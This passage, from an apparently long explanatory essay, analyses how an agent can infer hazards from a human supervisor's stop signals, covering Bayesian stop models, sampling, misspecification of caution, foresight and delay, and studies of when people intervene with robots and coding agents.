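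A method from network analysis shows where the Gamma comes from and how to make it exact. *Infinite Edge Partition Models for Overlapping Community Detection and Link Prediction* (Zhou, 2015) uses the same formula, 1 − exp(−rate), for the probability that two people in a network are linked. It assumes that each pair has a hidden count of interactions, which follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events. Two people are linked if they interact at least once. For stops, the hidden count would be the number of alarms the supervisor experiences in one step, with an average of αcy, and the supervisor would press the button if there is at least one.

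A quiet step then means zero alarms, and a stop means at least one. The agent can draw a plausible number of alarms at random for each stop. Given these counts, the posterior for c is exactly a Gamma distribution, a standard result that *Gamma Belief Networks* (2015) uses with the same link. The agent can alternate between drawing the counts and drawing c until it has enough samples. If αcy is small, the count for a stop is nearly always one, which gives the approximation above.

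### Many unknown costs

An agent in a realistic environment has to estimate the danger of many states, most of which it will never visit. Poletti and colleagues therefore describe each state and action by a list of numbers, called features, and assume that danger is a weighted sum of them:

c(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a)

The agent now has to learn the weights w. The expected danger ahead is again a weighted sum, in which each weight multiplies the discounted total of its feature along the expected path. A quiet step still contributes an exponential factor to the likelihood, which splits into a separate factor for each weight, but the factor for a stop can't be split this way. If the path ahead has two features that might be dangerous, a stop raises the agent's estimates of both weights. If later quiet steps then lower its estimate of one weight, its estimate of the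 other rises further.

Medical diagnosis has the same structure. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, study a model with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. In this model, the probability that a finding is absent is the exponential of minus a sum over the diseases present, just as the probability of a quiet step is the exponential of minus a sum over dangers. The work grows in proportion to the number of absent findings but exponentially with the number of present ones, and exact methods of the time could handle roughly 20 present findings. Half of the difficult cases in their test set had 36 or more, and they estimated that an exact calculation would take 50 years on average. An agent that has received hundreds of stops faces the same exponential growth if it tries to multiply out every term.

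Jaakkola and Jordan replace the exact calculation with simpler bounds. Poletti and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which draws random samples from the posterior. The agent starts with any set of weights and repeats the following steps:

1. Propose new weights by adding a little random noise to the present ones.
2. Compute r, the prior times the likelihood at the new weights, divided by the same product at the present weights.
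3. If r is 1 or more, move to the new weights. Otherwise move with probability r, and stay put if the move fails.
4. Record the current weights, even if they have not changed.

In the long run, the agent records weights from each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. In the corridor with γₕ = 0.8, cell 8 scores 0.151 and cell 4 scores 0.090, so a sampler at cell 8 that proposes cell 4 accepts the move with probability 0.59. The agent never has to compute the sum over all cells, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels. *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (2026) gives this as the reason the algorithm suits Bayesian problems.

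The size of the noise has to be tuned. If it is too small, the agent accepts almost every proposal but explores the posterior very slowly. If it is too large, most proposals land on implausible weights and the agent keeps its current ones. *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* cites target acceptance rates of 44% for one unknown and about 23% for several. Even a well-tuned sampler therefore rejects more than half its proposals, and *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) attributes this inefficiency to the proposals being random steps around the current value.

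### The full learning loop

Poletti and colleagues put this inference inside a loop, which Tschiatschek and colleagues write out as pseudocode. At the start, the agent has no record of stops or quiet steps, and its danger estimate is zero in every state. Its first policy is therefore chosen for reward alone, and only the supervisor protects the agent from hazards in the first round. The initial estimate of zero is slightly at odds with the exponential prior, whose mean is above zero.

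In each round, the agent runs its current policy and the supervisor decides at every step whether to stop it. When a stop comes, the agent stores the state together with the policy it was following, and the environment returns it to the start. It stores evidence of safety in a second file in the same form. After the round, the agent re-estimates the danger weights from everything in both files and looks for the policy that maximises

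E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ) − ĉ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where ĉ is the new danger estimate and γ is the discount factor of the task. The supervisor revises their belief about how the agent will behave, and the next round begins.

The agent has to store the policy it was following at each stop because the stop is evidence about where that policy was leading. A stop from round 3 is not direct evidence about the path the agent would take in round 50. To interpret the old stop, the agent needs the discounted feature totals that the interrupted run would have had if it had continued. In a simulator, the agent can return to the saved state and let the old policy continue without interference. On a real road, it can't observe the rest of the run, so it would need a predictive model of its surroundings, and errors in that model would make its estimates of danger less accurate.

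These totals do not depend on the danger weights, so the agent can compute them once and then try thousands of weights without working out a new policy for each. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) also avoids working out a new policy at each iteration, but it infers constraints from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations.

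Tschiatschek and colleagues use Bayesian inference because it can include prior knowledge and encourages exploration. Whether it encourages exploration depends on how the agent uses the posterior. Expected reward minus danger is linear in the danger costs, so an agent that maximises it needs only the posterior mean and ignores how uncertain that mean is. If the agent wrongly suspects that a region is dangerous, it stays away, observes no steps there without a stop signal, and has little chance to correct the mistake. An agent that planned each round using a random draw from the posterior would sometimes revisit such regions.

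### The 2023 simulation

Poletti and colleagues tested the loop in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments from OpenAI. The agent moved around a flat arena by turning and driving forward or backward. The arena had one goal and five evenly distributed hazards, which stayed in the same places. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to predict future reward. The danger features came from the critic's last hidden layer, just before its prediction.

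The agent first trained for 500 epochs to reach the goal as fast as possible, with no instruction to avoid the hazards. It then had 100 interactions with a simulated supervisor, who gave 10 pieces of feedback each time. The supervisor used the expected-danger formula with α = 1 and γₕ = 0.8. The comparison agents had no supervisor and trained for 500, 2,500 and 5,500 epochs. Over ten test episodes of 10,000 steps each, the supervised agent earned on average about five times as much reward as the best-trained of them and violated fewer constraints.

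Avoiding a hazard usually means a detour, but the safer agent probably earned more because the environment resets when the agent reaches a hazard, as Tschiatschek and colleagues mention. If this also happened during the tests, each collision erased the agent's progress towards the goal, so the safer behaviour was largely also the more rewarding one. We can therefore learn little from this result about hazards that an agent could earn more by crossing.

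The comparison also doesn't show how much the Bayesian inference contributed. The unsupervised agents received no feedback about the hazards, so the experiment shows that a thousand pieces of feedback help. A harder test would have been a comparison with an agent that received the same feedback and simply subtracted a fixed penalty near each stop.

Most importantly, the simulated supervisor followed the same formula that the agent used to interpret the stops. The simulation is good evidence that an agent can recover five hazards from this amount of feedback when its assumption about the supervisor is correct. To check the assumption itself, Poletti and colleagues used a survey of 100 volunteers.

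### Caution or danger?

Under the expected-danger model, the agent can learn only the product of caution α and the danger costs c. A prior over α and c will favour some combinations over others with the same product, and the agent will keep relying on that prior however much data it collects.

The agent can predict the next stop from the product of α and c, but it needs to know c separately to plan, because it subtracts c alone from the reward. Suppose the product is 4 for some hazard, and a shortcut through it is worth 3 points. An agent that assumes α = 1 infers a cost of 4 and avoids the shortcut, while one that assumes α = 2 infers a cost of 2 and takes it. An agent that mistakes a relaxed supervisor for a nervous one will therefore underestimate every danger by the same factor.

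A similar error is harmless in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a Boltzmann-rational person, a wrong rationality coefficient β only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant. The ranking of policies stays the same, so an agent that maximises the inferred reward behaves just as well. The error matters for the stop-signal agent because it combines the inferred danger with a task reward whose scale is already fixed. The error would be harmless under a strict limit of zero expected danger, since rescaling the danger does not change which states have zero danger.

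The agent needs information from outside the stops to set the scale. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β likewise requires a calibration reward function, meaning a case in which the designer already knows what the person wants. For stops, the designer could expose the supervisor to a hazard of agreed cost and count how often they press the button. In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023), the person instead states how careful they are. With that number, the learner could distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones in a simple grid world. The paper leaves inferring carefulness from behaviour to future work.

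If the agent knows the task reward, it can calibrate the Boltzmann model of the choice between standing still and going on from the stops themselves. In the earlier example, the probability of a stop fell from 0.73 to 0.12 when finishing the corridor became worth 3 points. The log-odds of a stop, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of no stop, therefore fell from 1 to −2. A drop of 3 for 3 points means that β = 1, and the stop rate without any reward then gives a hazard penalty of 1 point. In the expected-danger model, reward does not affect stops, so the agent cannot use them in this way to measure danger in points of reward.

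### Foresight or location?

An error about foresight changes where the agent thinks the danger is. Write D(s) for the expected danger in cell s of the corridor. It consists of the cost of that cell plus the discounted danger from the next one:

D(s) = c(s) + γₕ D(s + 1)

If the agent knows α, it can estimate D(s) from how often the supervisor stops it in each cell. It can then calculate each cell's cost as c(s) = D(s) − γₕ D(s + 1). Suppose the only hazard is in cell 10, with a cost of 1, and the supervisor's foresight is 0.8. The agent treats every cell as possibly dangerous and assumes one of three values for γₕ.

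| Cell | Cost inferred with γₕ = 0.8 (correct) | With γₕ = 0.3 | With γₕ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three columns predict the same stops, so a far-sighted supervisor who sees one hazard at the end of the corridor behaves like a supervisor with no foresight who thinks each cell is more dangerous than the last. An agent that underestimates the supervisor's foresight infers that harmless cells before the hazard are dangerous. With γₕ = 0.3, the inferred costs of cells 1 to 8 add up to 1.66, so the agent would not walk to cell 8 to collect a parcel worth 1 point.

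The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it makes the hazard look milder than it is. If the supervisor's true foresight is 0.3, nearly all the stops come in the last few cells. An agent that assumes 0.8 would expect a hazard of cost 1 to cause many stops much earlier, and it would need negative costs in some cells to explain why they did not occur. Since costs cannot be negative, its best fit after many runs is a hazard in cell 10 with a cost of about 0.21, roughly a fifth of the true value.

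The agent can also confuse severity with distance when it has the foresight right. With γₕ = 0.8, a hazard of cost 1 in cell 8 and a hazard of cost 1.25 in cell 9 produce identical stop probabilities in cells 1 to 8. The agent can tell them apart only in a run that reaches cell 9. If the hazard is in cell 8, the supervisor lets the agent reach cell 9 about once in 64 runs.

Changing its policy can help the agent work out which cells are dangerous. Suppose it starts turning back in cell 9 and the supervisor knows this. The stops will end if the supervisor was anticipating danger in cell 10 alone, but continue if the supervisor was reacting to danger in the cells where the stops occurred. If the supervisor has not noticed the change, the stops will continue even when only cell 10 is dangerous, and the agent will wrongly conclude that the whole corridor is dangerous.

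Discount factors also cause problems in inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models of human behaviour are not robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions do not affect what happens next. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes more broadly that very mild errors in the assumed behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

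Their proof about discounting doesn't apply directly to the expected-danger model. It relies on many different reward functions leading to the same behaviour in their models, even when every parameter is right. In the expected-danger model, the subtraction above gives a single cost for each cell if α and γₕ are right and the agent visits every cell often enough. But that cost is an average over the actions the policy takes there, so the agent learns nothing about the danger of actions it never tries.

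### Can features for reaching a goal describe a hazard?

The features are the last source of error. Poletti and colleagues take them from a critic trained to predict reward. If two states have the same features, the agent must give them the same danger cost, whatever the supervisor does.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of information a critic can leave out. An agent on an assembly line earns a reward for each good part it accepts and each defective part it rejects. If it always decides correctly, its future reward depends only on how many parts remain, so a critic can predict that reward perfectly without representing whether the current part is defective. Similarly, two points in the arena at the same distance from the goal could have the same value to an agent that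 has learned only to reach the goal, even if one of them is inside a hazard.

The error from such a mix-up is easy to calculate when the supervisor reacts only to present danger (α = 1). Suppose a hazard of cost 1 shares its features with a harmless spot that the agent visits equally often. The supervisor stops the agent 63% of the time at the hazard and never at the harmless spot. The best single estimate of the cost for both is 0.38, so the agent overestimates the danger of the harmless spot and underestimates that of the hazard, however much data it collects.

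Real critics compress their input less than this. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO and two related algorithms on 16 video games and measured what the features contained. When the PPO critic had its own network instead of sharing one with the actor, its features held 41% more information about future reward and 35% more about which level of the game the agent was in, though the agent may never need some of the level information. A critic that encodes the agent's exact position would be enough to mark out five hazards that never move. If the environment also reset at hazards during the first 500 epochs, the hazards reduced future reward, so representing them would have helped the critic predict it. The success of the 2023 simulation shows that the features were good enough for that arena. It is much weaker evidence that they would work for hazards that move, or for harms that don't affect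 the task reward, such as a scratch on a parked car.

The form of the model imposes two further limits. The general formula allows danger to depend on the action, but a PPO critic evaluates states, so its features cannot distinguish a gentle action from a violent one in the same state. The exponential prior also permits only positive weights. A feature that is large when the agent is far from a hazard would need a negative weight, so the agent cannot use it to lower the danger estimate.

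The agent may not find out that its features are inadequate. Posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so Bayesian inference returns the best available explanation even when all of them are poor. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a check for this in a method that learns a safety constraint from corrections such as "left" or "right". Its constraint is also a weighted sum of features, with one weight set to 1 to fix the scale. The paper proves an upper limit on the number of corrections the robot needs if some choice of weights matches the person's idea of safety. If no choice does, the method can flag the features as inadequate, and the designer can add more. The proof uses the direction of each correction, which a stop signal does not provide.

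## When do people actually stop a machine?

An agent that infers danger from stops relies on its stop model. In the 2023 simulation, the supervisor was built to follow that model. To find out whether people behave the same way, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers when they would stop an agent in a video. Other researchers have since recorded people supervising robot arms, a tunnel-exploring robot, and software agents that browse the web or write code. Most of these supervisors could do more than press a stop button, but all had to decide when to step in.

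### The survey of 100 volunteers

The volunteers watched nine videos online, each showing 5,000 time steps of an agent in the Safety Gym arena. The agent had trained only to reach the goal, and it hit at most one hazard per video. Only its starting point changed between videos. For each video, the volunteers said whether they would have stopped the agent and, if so, at which time step.

For four of the videos, Poletti and colleagues plotted the answers beside the expected-danger model's stop times. They fixed caution, α, at 1 and tried foresight values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.97 and 0.98. In every plotted video except the second, the median human stop time was close to the model's time for at least one of these values.

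This shows that the model can fit human stop times, but not that it can predict them. With four foresight values, the model has four chances to match the stop time in each video, and the value that works for one video may fail for the next. If foresight is a fixed trait of the supervisor, as the formula assumes, one value should work for all the videos. A stricter test would choose the value using some of the videos and then predict the stop times in the others. Because caution stayed at 1, any difference in caution would also change the best-fitting foresight value, so that value doesn't show how far ahead people were looking.

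The test may also have been easy to pass. For an agent heading straight for a hazard, raising foresight from 0.7 to 0.98 moves the median stop by only about 200 steps, or 4% of a 5,000-step video. A cruder rule, such as stopping 100 steps before every collision, might have come just as close to the human medians, but the plot doesn't include another rule for comparison.

The plotted times come only from volunteers who chose to stop the agent. Tschiatschek and colleagues chart the share of volunteers who would have stopped it for all nine videos, but they don't compare these shares with the model's probability of a stop. A learning agent treats the absence of a stop as evidence of safety, so the model needs to predict correctly both whether and when people stop it.

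Marking a time step in a video also differs from live supervision. The volunteers knew from the survey question to look for a reason to stop, and a needless stop had no consequences for them. A safety monitor in a robotaxi has to react in time, perhaps after an uneventful hour, and a needless stop may annoy the passenger or the driver behind. No agent was trained on the volunteers' answers, so we don't know whether one could have located the five hazards from their stops.

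### Predicting individual takeovers

*Q-OIL* includes a stricter test, in which formulas had to predict human takeovers that were not used to fit them. The data came from eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The table compares the stalled-progress formula with a rule based on the quality of the robot's current action, and with random guesses made at the same rate as the real takeovers.

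| Rule | Share of predicted takeovers that were correct | Share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The stalled-progress formula was the best of the three and predicted correctly about twice as often as chance. But it produced nearly five false alarms for each correct prediction. An agent that treated such a formula as an exact description of its supervisor would draw much too confident conclusions from each stop.

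"Stalled" is also a slightly misleading name for what the fitted formula detects. The best fit compared the value of the robot's situation with its value nine steps earlier and used a threshold of −0.158, so the formula raised the probability of a takeover only when the value had fallen by more than 0.158. With a threshold above zero, it would also have raised the probability for a robot that was standing still.

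The instructions may explain part of the result. The researchers had asked participants to intervene when the robot's behaviour looked unsuccessful or it was making too little progress. People who had no such instruction, or who had to watch for danger, might have reacted to something else.

### What people notice in a robot's motion

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, looked for the cues that prompt people to step in. Their data covered 120 participants, 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. In each episode, a robot arm carried a coloured shape towards a board and was supposed to put it in the hole of the same colour. The participant could take hold of the gripper at any time and guide it to the right place. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that successful placements would earn them a bonus. In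 fact, the arm followed scripted paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or missed the holes entirely, and everyone received the full bonus.

The timing model describes each moment of a path by seven features. Most of them depend on where the correct hole is.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Expected direction | How closely the arm's direction matches that of a smooth, natural-looking path to the goal |
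| Expected position | How far the arm is from where that smooth path would soon take it |
| Directness | How closely the arm's direction matches a straight line to the goal |
| Consistency | How closely the arm's direction matches its direction one step earlier |
| Legibility | How clearly the motion so far reveals that the arm is heading for the goal |
| Distance | How far the arm still is from the goal |
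| Optimality | How much the latest step changed the efficiency of the whole route, judged by its length |

A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, takes the features for the whole path and estimates the probability that the person has stepped in by each time step. The increase from one step to the next gives the probability of a correction at that step:

P(correction at t) = P(correction by t) − P(correction by t − 1)

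The researchers also trained the same network on the optimality feature alone. This baseline represents the common Boltzmann assumption that people become exponentially more likely to correct a robot as its behaviour gets worse. Over 200 random splits of the data, the seven-feature model better predicted whether a correction had happened by a given time step. Its advantage was largest when the data included late corrections. It also predicted the number of corrections more accurately.

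Route efficiency alone therefore doesn't explain well why these people stepped in. But the result doesn't refute the Boltzmann model of the choice between standing still and going on, because the baseline accounted for route length but not danger.

The researchers also removed the features one at a time. No single removal made the predictions much worse. Optimality mattered for most of the later corrections, and the two direction features mattered mainly for corrections before the last stretch of the path. Removing distance usually improved the predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to how far the robot still has to go than to whether it is moving as they expect. But several of the features overlap, so the remaining ones may have supplied the missing information, and a small effect doesn't prove that people ignored the removed feature.

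Wang and colleagues conclude that the decision to step in depends on the path so far as well as on the present state. Their own evidence is indirect, because they did not compare their network, which could use the earlier path, with one given only the present state. Its success therefore doesn't show that the history was necessary. The takeover data from *Q-OIL* are more direct, because progress over nine steps predicted takeovers better than the quality of the current action did.

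In the expected-danger model, an agent's earlier blunders affect its probability of being stopped only if they change the supervisor's belief about what it will do next. Two agents in the same state are equally likely to be stopped if the supervisor believes they follow the same policy, even if one of them blundered for a minute before getting there.

### Late corrections

Most people waited until the arm had nearly finished. Early corrections made up only 6.5% of the data, too few for Wang and colleagues to analyse separately. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the group's earlier paper on the experiment, covers 60 participants. When the arm took an ordinary, efficient route, people corrected a mostly successful robot with an average of 14% of the path left, and a mostly unsuccessful one with 5% left.

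One possible reason is that people couldn't tell which hole the arm was heading for. To test this, the researchers gave some participants a robot that used legible motion, meaning it exaggerated its movements to reveal its destination early. They found no evidence that these participants stepped in sooner. The low stakes may be a better explanation, since a shape in the wrong hole harmed nobody. If so, the same people might step in much earlier when a robot approaches a hot stove, and a foresight value fitted to one task could be wrong for another.

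### Can the timing reveal what the person wants?

Wang and colleagues also ran their timing model backwards, much as the corridor agent did with its stop model. For each possible goal position on the board, they calculated how probable it was that a person with that goal would step in when the participant did. If the arm turns away from the blue hole and the person grabs it a moment later, blue becomes more likely. They then combined the timing with the place where the person took hold of the gripper and the direction of the first push:

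P(goal | timing, push) ∝ P(timing | goal, path)^0.8 × P(push | goal)^0.2

Here "push" means both the grasp position and the initial direction. The exponents set the weight of each source of evidence. The researchers chose the values that worked best in a trial on corrections from the first 80% of the path.

Combining the time at which a correction started with the push gave a more accurate estimate of the goal than using either alone, as long as the researchers left out the corrections made latest in the movement. With those included, the combined estimate was less accurate than the one from the push alone. Late in the movement, the gripper is usually close to the right hole, so its position nearly reveals the goal, and with little of the path left, timing adds little information. The fixed weight of 0.8 may have made this worse, because it favours timing even when timing is uninformative.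 The time at which a correction ended did not help, since people usually let go of the gripper very near the goal.

These were physical corrections, and the improvement came from adding timing to a push. A stop signal would have provided only the timing, so we can't tell from this result how much an agent could learn from a button press. Taking hold of a moving arm also requires more effort than pressing a button, which could make people wait longer. And the robot inferred where the person wanted it to go, whereas an agent learning from stop signals has to infer what the person wants it to avoid.

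### Less patience with a competent robot

The 2025 paper compared a competent robot, which would have succeeded without help in 75% of its 64 trials, with an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. Each participant supervised only one robot. The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later than the incompetent one, but participants corrected it earlier.

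| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before a correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Average time before a correction, ordinary motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Trials that would have succeeded but that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Trials that were going to fail and that people left alone | 2.8% | 11.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the missed failures, even though the incompetent robot needed help in 48 trials and the competent one in only 16. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second, and fatigue would have had the opposite effect. The differences in needless and missed corrections also remained when the researchers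 discarded the first 32 trials.

This result fits poorly with the stop models that include the supervisor's expectations. Both the expected-danger model and the formula from Korkmaz and Bıyık predict that a supervisor who expects good behaviour will intervene less. In this experiment, the people with the better robot intervened more readily when there was nothing to correct. If the same thing happens as one robot improves, its supervisor's effective caution will rise during training, and an agent that assumes constant caution would interpret the extra stops as newly discovered danger. The experiment didn't test this, because no participant saw a robot improve.

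### Experience and personal style

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the stop-signal setting, because each run ended at the first intervention. Its 27 participants watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels, each with a point where the robot got into difficulty. They intervened by placing a marker on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same behaviour before intervening, so differences in timing came from the people.

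Novices stepped in earlier than participants with more experience. They tended to react to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot standing still beside a wall. Experienced operators more often gave the robot time to free itself. One participant with intermediate experience described waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovers by then. The novices' interventions did not help much, since the robot explored about as much ground after them as when nobody intervened.

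An early stop can therefore come from a supervisor who sees far ahead or from one who doesn't know that the robot can recover. An agent that uses the expected-danger model would treat both as signs of high caution, long foresight or serious danger. The evidence about experience is limited, since only five participants were experienced operators. The statistical analysis also treats each person's four runs as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Timing also depended more on the tunnel than on expertise.

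People also differ in how they share control. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a software agent that operates websites. Some hardly ever intervened, some stepped in often and alternated with the agent, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance and used an algorithm to sort people into them, so the study does not show that there are exactly four styles. But the differences are large enough to cast doubt on any model that assumes all supervisors are equally cautious. An agent that pools records from different supervisors will give the same weight to silence from someone who hardly ever intervenes as to silence from someone who often does.

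Participants said they stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, struggled with a complicated page or ignored a requirement such as a price limit. Sometimes they had left out a preference and noticed only when the agent acted against it. Guo and colleagues also report that people stopped the agent to prevent mistakes, especially ones they couldn't undo. These pre-emptive stops are the closest match to the expected-danger model, and they were particularly common in tasks that people had already repeated because of earlier errors.

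### Interrupting a coding agent

Much larger records exist for coding agents, which write and run software for a user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's own agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), and experienced users did so in about 9%.

This looks like the opposite of the tunnel study, in which experienced people held back. New users probably interrupted less because they more often checked actions in advance. When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. New users let it skip this step in only about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The number of stops therefore depends partly on the supervisor's other controls, which none of the stop models accounts for.

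Anthropic also used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason, and danger was not among the reasons listed. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. Smaller groups of users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

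The list covers only about two thirds of the interruptions, and some of the "corrections" may have prevented harm. Coding mistakes are also often easy to undo. We therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often people would stop a car or a robot because of danger. But they do show that an agent would usually be wrong if it treated every interruption during coding as a sign of danger.

Independent data also suggest that users who don't interrupt an agent may still object to what it did. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. After about 46% of prompts, they objected once the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These objections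 were about ten times as common as interruptions.

It is often sensible to let a coding agent finish its turn, even when it is making a mistake, because half the turns in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds or less and the user can usually discard bad code. An uninterrupted turn is therefore weak evidence that the user was satisfied. If a machine could cause immediate and permanent harm, the absence of a stop would be stronger evidence of safety, because a supervisor who saw the harm coming would have a strong reason to stop the machine.

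Even an explicit approval may mean little. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but the company suggests that users can come to approve them out of habit. Anthropic makes this point while arguing for fewer requests, so it has an interest in the conclusion. If some users do approve without reading, their approvals will look the same in the agent's log as those from users who checked the command.

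## What can an agent learn when the stop comes late?

The calculations so far assume that the agent halts in the same time step as the supervisor decides to halt it. But a person needs time to notice a danger and press a button, and the agent keeps moving during that time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second. Its log shows where it was when the stop arrived, which may be well past the place that alarmed the supervisor.

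### Why stops come late

Some delay is unavoidable because nobody reacts instantly. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that people need at least 0.2 seconds to respond to an agent's behaviour. An agent that acts ten times a second takes two to six steps during a reaction time of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Distraction can add a few seconds or several minutes, and a supervisor who looks away for long enough will not stop the agent at all.

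Other stops come late even though the supervisor is watching closely. Small errors, such as a slow drift out of a lane, may go unnoticed until they add up. The supervisor may also notice a mistake at once but wait to see whether the agent recovers, as some experienced operators did in the tunnel study. Zhu and colleagues noticed such waiting in their experiments with simulated cars. At other times their human expert failed to react in time, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect delays to grow during training, because a supervisor who trusts an improving agent will give it more time to correct itself.

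These causes need different treatment. A slow reaction is a gap between the decision to stop the agent and the stop signal. A distracted supervisor makes no decision while looking away, so steps without a stop signal during that period are not evidence of safety. When small errors build up, the supervisor may respond promptly to the total, and the agent then needs the accumulated-error formula rather than a correction for reaction time. Deliberate waiting is the hardest to model because its length depends on the danger. A supervisor can wait while a robot is stuck beside a wall, but not while it rolls towards a staircase.

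### A likelihood that includes the delay

To correct for reaction time, the agent adds up the ways in which the stop could have come about. If the stop arrived at step t, the supervisor may have decided at step t, at step t − 1, and so on. Write q(d) for the probability that a stop takes d steps to arrive, and p(i) for the stop model's probability that the supervisor decides to stop at step i, given a hypothesis about the danger. Then

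P(stop arrives at step t) = Σ_d q(d) · p(t − d) · Πᵢ (1 − p(i))

where the product runs over the steps i before t − d. The steps between the decision and the stop do not appear in the formula. The agent recorded them as quiet, but the supervisor had already decided, so they are no evidence of safety. The same caution applies to the end of a run without a stop, since a decision in the last few steps may have come too late to take effect.

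In the earlier corridor example, a supervisor with a foresight of 0.3 stops the agent in cell 4. This time the agent knows that every stop takes two steps to arrive, so the supervisor must have let it pass in cell 1 and decided to stop it in cell 2. If the hazard is in cell 2, the probability of no stop in cell 1 is 0.74 and the probability of a stop in cell 2 is 0.63, which gives a score of 0.47. For a hazard in cell 3, the score is 0.91 × 0.26, or 0.24. The agent divides each score by the sum over all cells, as before.

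| Cell with the hazard | Posterior if the agent ignores the delay | Posterior if the delay is two steps | Posterior if the delay is 0, 1 or 2 steps, each equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.05 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |

An agent that ignores the delay attributes the stop to cell 4 and assigns zero probability to cells 2 and 3, the two most likely places. Later evidence can't raise a probability of zero, so a single late stop can permanently prevent the agent from finding the hazard.

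The error is less absolute if the agent estimates a separate cost for every cell, but more data doesn't remove it. Suppose the hazard is in cell 5 and every stop arrives two steps late. After many runs, an agent that ignores the delay will estimate a cost of 1 for cell 7 and 0 for every other cell. This estimate fits the recorded stops almost perfectly, but the agent will walk through the hazard in cell 5 to fetch something from cell 6.

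If the agent doesn't know the delay, it can only narrow the hazard down to a stretch of corridor. In the last column of the table, cells 2, 3 and 4 have a combined probability of 0.79, and none is much more likely than the others. The agent also learns almost nothing about the delay, since the three possible delays have probabilities of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. It would learn more if it knew where the hazard was. If the hazard were known to be in cell 3, for example, the agent could rule out an immediate stop, and a delay of one step would have a probability of 0.64. Designers could therefore measure a supervisor's delay by staging a few hazards in known places, much as they could measure caution.

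Changing the agent's speed is another way to separate delay from location. Suppose a supervisor decides to stop the agent whenever it enters the dangerous cell, and the stop takes effect two steps later. At one cell per step, the agent halts two cells past the hazard. At half that speed, it halts one cell past it. With no delay, it would halt in the dangerous cell at either speed. The comparison is less clear-cut with real people, because a supervisor may allow for a faster machine by deciding earlier.

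Delay also weakens the supervisor's protection. In the earlier example with a hazard in cell 10 and a foresight of 0.8, about 3% of runs reached the hazard. A two-step delay raises this to 13%, because when the supervisor decides to stop the agent in cell 8 or 9, the stop comes too late to keep it out of the hazard. For a supervisor with a foresight of 0.3, the same delay raises the rate from 65% to 96%.

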